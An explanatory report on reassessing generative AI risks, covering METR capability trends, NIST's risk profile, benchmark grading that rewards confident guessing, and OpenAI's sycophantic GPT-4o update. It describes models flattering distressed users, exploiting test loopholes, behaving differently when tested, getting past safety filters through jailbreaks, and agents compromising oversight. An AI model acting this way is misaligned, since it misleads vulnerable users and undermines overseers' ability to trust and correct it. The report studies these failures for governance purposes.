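# Reassessing AI Risks and Revising Governance: Ten Cases from Generative AI

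## Why a risk assessment of an AI system goes out of date

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Older AI systems mostly sort or score things, as a spam filter does with email. A generative system runs on a model, a very large collection of numbers (its weights) that a developer sets by training the software on enormous amounts of data. The models behind familiar chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also write programs, browse the web and carry out long jobs with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Few companies can afford to build one, so most organisations that offer AI services are deployers, which use or sell a service built on somebody else's model.

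A system that writes good software can also write malicious software, and one that gives medical advice can give bad advice to many people. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe such a harm is, given the system's abilities, tendencies, users and safeguards. Tendencies differ from abilities because a model may be able to write malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter on the model's answers, a limit on who gets access, or security against theft of the model's weights. Assessors use standard sets of test tasks and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail or cause harm. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published with the model.

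What happens next depends on governance mechanisms, which are the rules, roles and procedures that govern how anyone may build, release, use or withdraw a system. Examples include a law that requires testing and a committee with the power to stop a release. Some developers also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding safeguards or stopping.

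A risk assessment describes one system at one date. The system's abilities, users and safeguards change afterwards, sometimes within weeks, and the tests used to assess it also lose their value.

### What changes after the assessment

The most obvious cause is a new version of the model. Suppose a software firm assessed a service built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, then switched to Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates that Opus 4 has a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person about an hour and 40 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the estimated task length is 5 hours and 20 minutes. The firm might have made the switch by editing one line of a settings file, and its assessment would now describe a much weaker system than the one its customers were using.

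A model can also do more without changing. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They may ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or collect many answers and keep the best (best-of-N). In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect results. When METR ran the same tasks through two such set-ups, OpenAI's o3 model reached 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. The gap nearly disappeared on a larger set of tasks, so the effect is inconsistent. Still, a user with a better set-up than the assessor's may get more out of a model than the assessment recorded.

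New users and new uses can raise the risk even when the model and its tools stay the same. A company might buy a chatbot to summarise meetings, and a year later managers might be using it to rank job applicants. That new use involves personal data, discrimination law and people who never agreed to deal with a machine. In guidance for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the consultant Jodi Daniels advises companies to find out what data employees put into a system and compare that with the assessment the company made before buying it.

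Attackers and defenders learn from each other. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for filters that its staff would keep retraining as monitoring, red teaming and paid bug-hunters found new jailbreaks. An assessment that relied on such a filter in March may understate the risk by June if someone has found a new way around the filter, or overstate it if engineers have blocked an old one. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper on regulation from climate to AI, calls risks "reactive" when they arise because people get around a rule.

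Finally, tests become less useful over time. If every new model scores close to full marks on a test, the test cannot show how much better the latest one is. METR's current set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Some tasks also turn out to have loopholes that let a model score without doing the work, and testers have to repair or drop those tasks. A model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

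### When to assess again

If a risk assessment expires, it makes sense to repeat it as part of a cycle. Someone assesses the risk, someone with authority decides whether it is acceptable, the organisation adjusts its safeguards or rules, and the assessor later starts again with fresh evidence. This cycle can break between assessment and adjustment. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed US programmes for revising old rules. They found that the federal highway safety agency had actively studied how its past rules had worked, but the agency staff they interviewed knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule. Other agencies changed or dropped rules without seriously trying to learn what the rules had done.

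Something has to start the loop again. A reassessment trigger is a date, a measured change or an event that requires a new assessment.

Review dates are the easiest to write down and check, and the EU and California have put some into law. But they aren't tied to changes in the technology, so a yearly review may come ten months too late, and a quarterly one may rush testers. People also miss review dates. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years, but McCray and his co-authors report that the agency has fallen behind that schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to.

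A trigger tied to measured capability, usually a capability threshold, follows the technology more closely, but it is only as reliable as the measurement. A developer might, for example, have promised new safeguards once a model could manage eight-hour (480-minute) tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model had reached that threshold. A threshold also has no effect until somebody runs the test, so a capability trigger still needs a date or an event to prompt testing.

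The last group consists of events. The IAPP guidance lists several that should lead to an off-schedule review, including an update to the model, a change in how the company uses it, a new law, a security breach, and outputs that "don't look right". The first three can prompt a review before anyone gets hurt. The others often mean that the harm has already begun, and they lead to a review only if someone notices the problem, reports it and reaches a person who can act. People may also disagree about how large an update must be to require a review. The guidance recommends regular scheduled reviews in addition to those triggered by events, which is sound because the way people use a system may change slowly without ever producing an event.

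### How much can change between two tests

A short calculation shows what is at stake in the choice of interval. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a developer tests it every *T* months, then *T*/*d* doublings fit between one test and the next, and the ability grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly tests, about 2.8 between half-yearly tests, and 8 between yearly tests. Doubling the interval squares the growth factor, so testing half as often more than doubles the increase between tests.

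METR's work on task length gives empirical values for *d*. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. As METR explains, task length here measures difficulty, not how long the AI system takes, which is usually much less.

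The rate of growth depends on the starting year. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days (the often-quoted "seven months") for models from 2019 onwards, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The table applies the formula to each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth over 3 months | Over 6 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the example above) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
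| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |

The four-month example is therefore close to the middle estimate but slower than the most recent one. A developer who wanted the ability to no more than double between tests would have to set *T* equal to *d*, which at the fastest rate means testing about every three months. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, and at an 89-day doubling time, the ability grows by about another tenth during a two-week delay.

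The doubling time looks fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons were less robust, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis included failed human attempts. The estimates are therefore more reliable for choosing a test interval, which depends on the doubling time, than for enforcing a threshold, which depends on the horizon itself.

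An eightfold increase in the time horizon does not, however, mean eight times the danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend also covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. The ability to manipulate people, or to help with a biological weapon, may have quite a different doubling time, and an assessor would have to measure it separately.

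Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure may not match performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work, all at an 80 per cent success rate. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, which would mean a larger *d* for messy everyday tasks. Naam is a commentator comparing measures that different organisations built for different purposes, so the exact ratios call for some caution, but their direction fits METR's finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

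The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a new model arrives all at once. A developer who tests every new model before release catches the largest jumps, so the interval then matters mainly for what people learn to do with a model already in use. Measurement also may not improve with practice. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

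### Collingridge's dilemma and planned adaptation

Deciding when to regulate a technology was difficult long before generative AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life its harms are unknown, and by the time they are clear, people and businesses depend on it and change is expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Legal scholars add the pacing problem, which is that legislatures and courts by design move more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, where many risks have come to light only after wide deployment.

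How serious the dilemma is depends on how a developer releases a model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, engineers can change or withdraw it in a day, although this will hurt customers who have built products on it. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Waiting has drawbacks too. Where regulators learn about a harm mainly by watching people use a technology, a delay postpones their learning as well as the harm, and an early release that can be reversed may teach them more. This argument is not persuasive where one failure could be catastrophic.

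Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to favour technologies and decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong. Much recent writing on AI takes a similar approach. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that the rules have to evolve along with the technology, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends periodic review and updating as the default for any emerging technology. A proposal in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, goes further. Legislators would pass several sets of rules in advance, and the measured effects of AI would determine which set comes into force. This would save time, but legislators would have to foresee the possible effects of AI, which Collingridge said they could not do early on.

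McCray and colleagues define the idea most exactly. Their term is planned adaptation, which requires a prior commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. It is rare; five of the 32 US initiatives they examined qualified. Over half failed an earlier check on whether anyone had carried out the initiative and changed substantive rules. Six of those were promises to review rules every few years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

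The best of the five was the EPA's programme for air pollution. Agency scientists summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on health, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research effort to inform the coming reviews. The results changed what the agency regulated. It had begun with visible black smoke, moved to particles under 10 micrometres when studies tied the smaller ones to disease, and later set a limit for particles of 2.5 micrometres.

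One worry is that a rule open to revision is also open to loosening, and that the pressure to loosen it will be greatest when following it becomes burdensome. Anthropic, for example, lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. With a four-month doubling time, that change raises the growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. Anthropic said that rushed elicitation makes for poor tests, which is plausible, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same reason.

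*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which favours treating rules as provisional, argues that the power to adapt strengthens governance because it keeps institutions in line with how systems behave. That holds if evidence drives the revisions, and the usual way to ensure this is to log each change, give reasons for it and let outsiders review it. The air-quality programme suggests this can work. Its reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others, as one would expect if evidence influenced the decisions, and the outside committee protects its control over the science.

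A log by itself only shows that a policy was loosened, and written reasons only give critics something to dispute. The EPA's critics could also sue, and courts ordered the agency to carry out reviews it had put off. A company that rewrites its own voluntary policy faces no such order unless a law or contract provides for one.

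## NIST's list of risks particular to generative AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. ChatGPT had come out only two months before the release, so NIST had done most of the drafting before chatbots were widely used.

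The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and the authority to stop a release. Map covers what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measure covers testing, and manage covers what the organisation does about the results. For example, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records would set a minimum accuracy for release and name the person who approves the release (govern). Doctors would describe how they plan to use the summaries and what an error could do (map). Staff would then compare a sample of summaries with the records (measure), and the hospital would accept the remaining errors, add a human check or drop the plan (manage).

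A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. In July 2024 NIST published one for generative AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, also known as NIST AI 600-1. It keeps the four functions and adds twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, with tables of suggested actions for each function. Some of these actions are effectively reassessment triggers, though the profile doesn't call them that. One is to re-evaluate the risks when adapting a model to a new field, and to set up warnings in case people start using it in a new field anyway. Another is to review the organisation's original reasons for judging a system safe. Each organisation decides how often to carry out reviews, and because the guidance is voluntary, none has to show that it follows the profile.

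### Why generative AI needs its own tests

A developer can test a spam filter by running it on 10,000 labelled emails and counting the mistakes. Each email has one right label, the filter normally gives the same answer every time, and sorting email is all it does. A question put to a chatbot often has many acceptable answers, the chatbot may answer differently each time, and people use it for many kinds of task.

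Its answers vary between runs because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. One good answer is therefore weak evidence. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability *q*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

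1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 1 per cent of runs, a tester who runs it ten times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance. If users send the prompt 100,000 times, they will get about 1,000 harmful answers.

Many tasks also have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of a document may not share a sentence, so a tester can't simply check them against an answer key. Human graders disagree, and many tests now use a language model as the grader, which may mark a confident but wrong answer as correct. NIST recommends that testers estimate the error in their measures and check that each one measures what it is meant to, which is hard for a concept like "hateful content".

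One model may draft contracts, tutor children and write software, but good results on contracts are weak evidence that it tutors well. NIST advises against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. It suggests adding red teaming, trials in real settings and user feedback. It also concedes that the science of measuring AI is "generally immature".

### The twelve risks

NIST does not sort its twelve risks into new and worsened ones, so the third column below is an inference from its descriptions. The tests come mainly from its suggested actions.

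| Risk | What it is | New or worsened? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons | Worsened | Try to get weapons help past the safeguards |
| Confabulation | Confident but false content | Largely new | Compare answers with known facts; check citations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, or advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Worsened | Red-team the system; have people label a sample of real outputs |
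| Data privacy | Leaks or correct guesses of personal information | Worsened | Try to extract training data and personal details |
| Environmental impacts | Harm from the computing that training and use require | Worsened | Measure or estimate energy and water use |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unequal treatment of groups; outputs that are too alike | Bias worsened; sameness partly new | Compare results across groups and languages; change one personal detail in a prompt |
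| Human-AI configuration | Too much or too little trust in a system, or emotional reliance on it | Worsened | Study users; record when people overrule the system |
| Information integrity | Cheap, large-scale false or misleading content | Worsened | Measure how often tools for authenticating content make mistakes |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems | Both | Red-team for malicious code, prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) and poisoned training data |
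| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets | Worsened | Look for memorised text; count infringements and takedown requests |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Worsened | Search training data; test outputs |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly checked data, models and software from suppliers | Worsened | Check suppliers against incident databases; retest models built on other people's models |

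The suggested actions do not cover these risks evenly. About 30 of the measurement actions relate to information integrity, about ten to confabulation and four to environmental impacts. NIST had limited its public working group to governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where content came from), which falls mostly under information integrity. The number of actions for a risk therefore does not show how serious NIST considered it.

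Some entries also describe the models available when the profile was written. The profile reports research in which chatbots gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than a search engine, and it recommends continued monitoring. An organisation that copied only the finding into its own risk assessment would be assessing models from 2024 or earlier.

### Confabulation

NIST prefers the term "confabulation" for confident false output, which most people call "hallucination", and notes the objection that the popular word attributes human characteristics to software. Its definition also covers answers that stray from the prompt or contradict an earlier answer in the same conversation. The harm usually comes when somebody believes the output. A false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, and a made-up citation can make a false answer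 look verified.

NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how the models work, since they produce text that statistically resembles their training text, which need not make it true. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four at OpenAI, make this argument exact for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns in a vast body of text. They compare producing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. On a test made half of valid statements and half of random errors, they prove that

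rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − corrections

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Calibration roughly means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, so a model that does well in pretraining will still produce errors.

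Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed.

Other errors come from a poor model and may disappear with a better one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, likely because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. A confabulation rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, and improvement on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

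The proof does not show that confabulation is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never confabulate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. Theorists also define confabulation in different ways. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, uses an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that defines truth only by the source text. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Two testers with different reference texts could report different hallucination rates for the same model, so a published rate means little unless the reference text is named.

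### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers adjust a model to make it more helpful and accurate. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it has little evidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

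Two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions reliably. If the first abstains on the other 30 while the second guesses and gets 6 right, the first scores 70 and the second 76, so the model with 24 false answers ranks above the model with none.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average value is

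*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with 60 per cent confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. The table gives the average value of answering at several targets.

| Confidence in the answer | Ordinary grading (*t* = 0) | *t* = 0.5 (error costs 1) | *t* = 0.75 (error costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
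|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a target of 0.75, the guessing model in the example drops from 76 points to 4, and the cautious one keeps its 70.

Researchers had used penalties for errors before, but mostly without stating them in the question. Stating the target lets a tester raise it and check that the model abstains more often. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. They doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing.

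The rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate, and post-training can make it less so. An OpenAI graph reprinted in the paper shows GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. A model that is 80 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time would still answer at *t* = 0.75, and lose 0.6 points on average. Even with search tools, a model has an incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

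The rule also treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the harm an error does depends on the use, which a deployer often knows but the designer of a general benchmark cannot. If a hospital judges that a false answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, it should test at *t* = 0.9.

The paper reports no trial of a model trained under the rule, so the case for the rule rests on incentives. The diagnosis is convincing but incomplete, because it places too little responsibility on developers. OpenAI could reward abstention in its own training before the benchmarks change, if it were willing to accept somewhat lower leaderboard rankings.

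### Criticism of the list

NIST published a draft of the profile for comment before finalizing it. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (May 2024), Murray, Schuett and colleagues called the draft a commendable first step but objected to how it divided up the risks. All six authors worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, but said the views were their own.

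Murray and colleagues objected mostly on practical grounds. A company that wants to make one person answerable for each risk needs categories that overlap little and that group problems with similar remedies. The draft's "human-AI configuration" put people's aversion to automation together with deceptive abilities in models. "Information security" combined a danger (help for hackers) with a missing safeguard (protection of a model's weights). Murray and colleagues did not consider the value chain a risk in its own right, since badly sourced data does harm by making some other risk worse. They also asked NIST to mark the core actions, because its "foundational" label still covered several hundred actions.

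The final version addressed some of these points. It removed deception from the definition of human-AI configuration and moved hateful content out of the bias category, which Murray and colleagues had suggested limiting to inequality and discrimination. A footnote gives one possible grouping of the risks into malfunction, misuse and effects on society. But the information security category still combines the danger with the missing safeguard, and the value chain is still listed as a risk.

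Murray and colleagues also proposed six additions: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure (for example, many employers using the same biased model), loss of human control over AI, and interference in elections. None became a separate risk, although the final text mentions several, including effects on labour markets and the repeated use of one model. NIST had decided to cover only risks with existing evidence and to leave out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. This makes the list easier to defend, but a company that used the twelve risks as a complete checklist would not prepare for a serious harm until someone had documented it.

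### Revisions since 2024

NIST said it would revise the profile as evidence of new risks appeared. The best-known instruction to revise its guidance came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the 2023 framework. The instruction does not mention the profile, but the same edit there would affect a quarter of the listed risks, namely information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

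A government can reasonably decide that a standards institute should not define misinformation, but deleting the word does not change how often a model produces false news. Organisations that take their tests from NIST may also stop testing for it. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised framework as in progress.

In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a NIST programme that will grade models on private test data. Keeping the data private helps because the questions cannot have been in a model's training data.

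Most of the newer work concerns AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. Like NIST, both now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. Murray and colleagues wanted a similar risk, loss of control, on the list in 2024. After a control incident, the operator should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume, and should notify the government.

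In November NIST announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The planned work includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users. A week later NIST (2026) issued a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage, open for comment until 18 December. On 24 November it sought comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference between what people can do with and without AI help. The profile's 2024 finding on biological weapons was based on the same comparison.

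## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

NIST's 2024 list of risks included emotional reliance on AI, under "human-AI configuration". Nine months later, OpenAI updated ChatGPT without testing for sycophancy, a closely related problem in which a model tends to flatter users or agree with them more than it should.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT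 each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How training on approval led to flattery

OpenAI had changed the model through post-training, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

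OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified score with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If *w* is the weight on user approval, then

score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. At *w* = 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At *w* = 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two adjustments that each added 0.2 to the weight would look harmless in separate tests but cause flattery when combined. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in its April update, where each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its staff often test small adjustments separately before combining them. The company called this an early assessment, so how much the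 thumbs signal contributed remains uncertain.

### Why no test stopped the release

OpenAI had four main kinds of check for an update like this one.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
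| Hands-on testing by expert staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |

The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem, because it relied partly on users' thumbs ratings. Training the model on the same kind of ratings had helped to cause the problem by rewarding it for winning approval, so it would score well on them in the test.

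Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but its release tests included neither. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, did not cover these harms. Managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's concerns, and they released the update. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

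OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. These changes address what went wrong, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI still decides how much unease among its testers is enough to stop a release.

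OpenAI also admitted that it had paid too little attention to the fact that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

### Users in distress

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025). In November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (Ortutay, 2025). Courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

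In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the same month as the Raines' suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A test based on a single question and answer cannot detect this degradation.

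In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of distress and reported results for an updated version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as graded by clinicians | Automated test score, August version → October version |
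|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The suicide estimate therefore means at least

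0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This is an estimate of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many of them may have been in crisis before they opened it.

Such rare events are also hard to count. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 560 people correctly and 999 wrongly, giving an apparent rate of 0.16 per cent, more than double the true rate of 0.07 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

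For the clinical comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had flipped coins. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two models more than it creates one, so the improvement over GPT-4o is probably real. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in ordinary use had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent since the August version of GPT-5, with the largest drop for emotional reliance.

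OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that these tests did not exist when the August version launched, and that staff ran them on it afterwards. Millions of people had already been using that version, which scored 27 per cent on one of them. The October update improved some results, but the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 per cent.

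### What other researchers found

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, showed that the problem extended beyond one update. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

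They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, which helps to explain why OpenAI's A/B test looked good. The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they later did.

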